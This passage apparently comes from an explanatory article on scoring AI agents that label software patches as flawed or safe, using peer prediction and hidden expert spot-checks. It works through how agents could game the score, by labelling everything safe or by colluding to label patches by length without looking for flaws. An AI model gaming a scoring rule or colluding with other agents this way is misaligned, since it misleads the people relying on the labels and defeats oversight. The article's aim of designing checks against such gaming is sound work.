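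Running the old and new versions side by side for a while is better still, because comparing them on the same questions removes much of the effect of luck. Testing the new model on old questions can't replace this, since it may have learned the answers in training. The aggregator should also keep every version's results attached to the same account. Otherwise, a contributor with a bad record could make a trivial change and start again with a clean one.

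### Tasks that never resolve

Some tasks have no outcome to score against. For example, people may never find out whether a patch contains a hidden security flaw. Peer prediction needs no outcome because it pays contributors according to how their answers relate to those of others.

Suppose 10% of patches have a flaw. Two agents label the patches "flawed" or "safe", and each has an 80% chance of being right on any patch, independently of the other. Both are right on 64% of patches and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Paying for agreement alone would encourage laziness, because an agent that labeled everything "safe" would agree with an honest one on 74% of patches.

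A better rule subtracts the agreement that would arise even if the labels had nothing to do with the patches:

score = agreement on the same patch − agreement between labels for different patches

For the honest agents, the second figure is 62%, so their score is about 6 points. The lazy agent scores zero, because its agreement with the honest agent is 74% in both cases. However, the rule depends heavily on the agents making independent mistakes.

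| Behaviour of the two agents | Agreement on the same patch | Agreement on different patches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest, with independent errors | 68% | 62% | 6 |
| One honest, one labels everything safe | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Both honest, with identical errors | 100% | 62% | 38 |
| Both label the longer half of patches flawed | 100% | 50% | 50 |

Honest agents that share a language model could earn about six times as much as independent ones without being more accurate. Agents that collude to label patches by length could earn nearly eight times as much without looking for flaws.

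Pairing agents with different owners and language models would help, but shared models can be hard to spot. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) describes trading agents whose main models came from four families but that all delegated research to the same few models. GPT-5.5 handled about 60% of the recorded research steps. An estimate based only on the main models would have overstated how independent the agents were.

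The aggregator can also have experts check a random sample of patches without telling the agents which ones. It should score agents separately on flawed and safe patches, because an agent that labels everything safe would be right 90% of the time. A random sample of 100 patches would contain only about ten flawed ones, so the aggregator may need to plant more flaws. Agents that find planted flaws may still miss real ones, especially if the planted flaws are easier to recognise.
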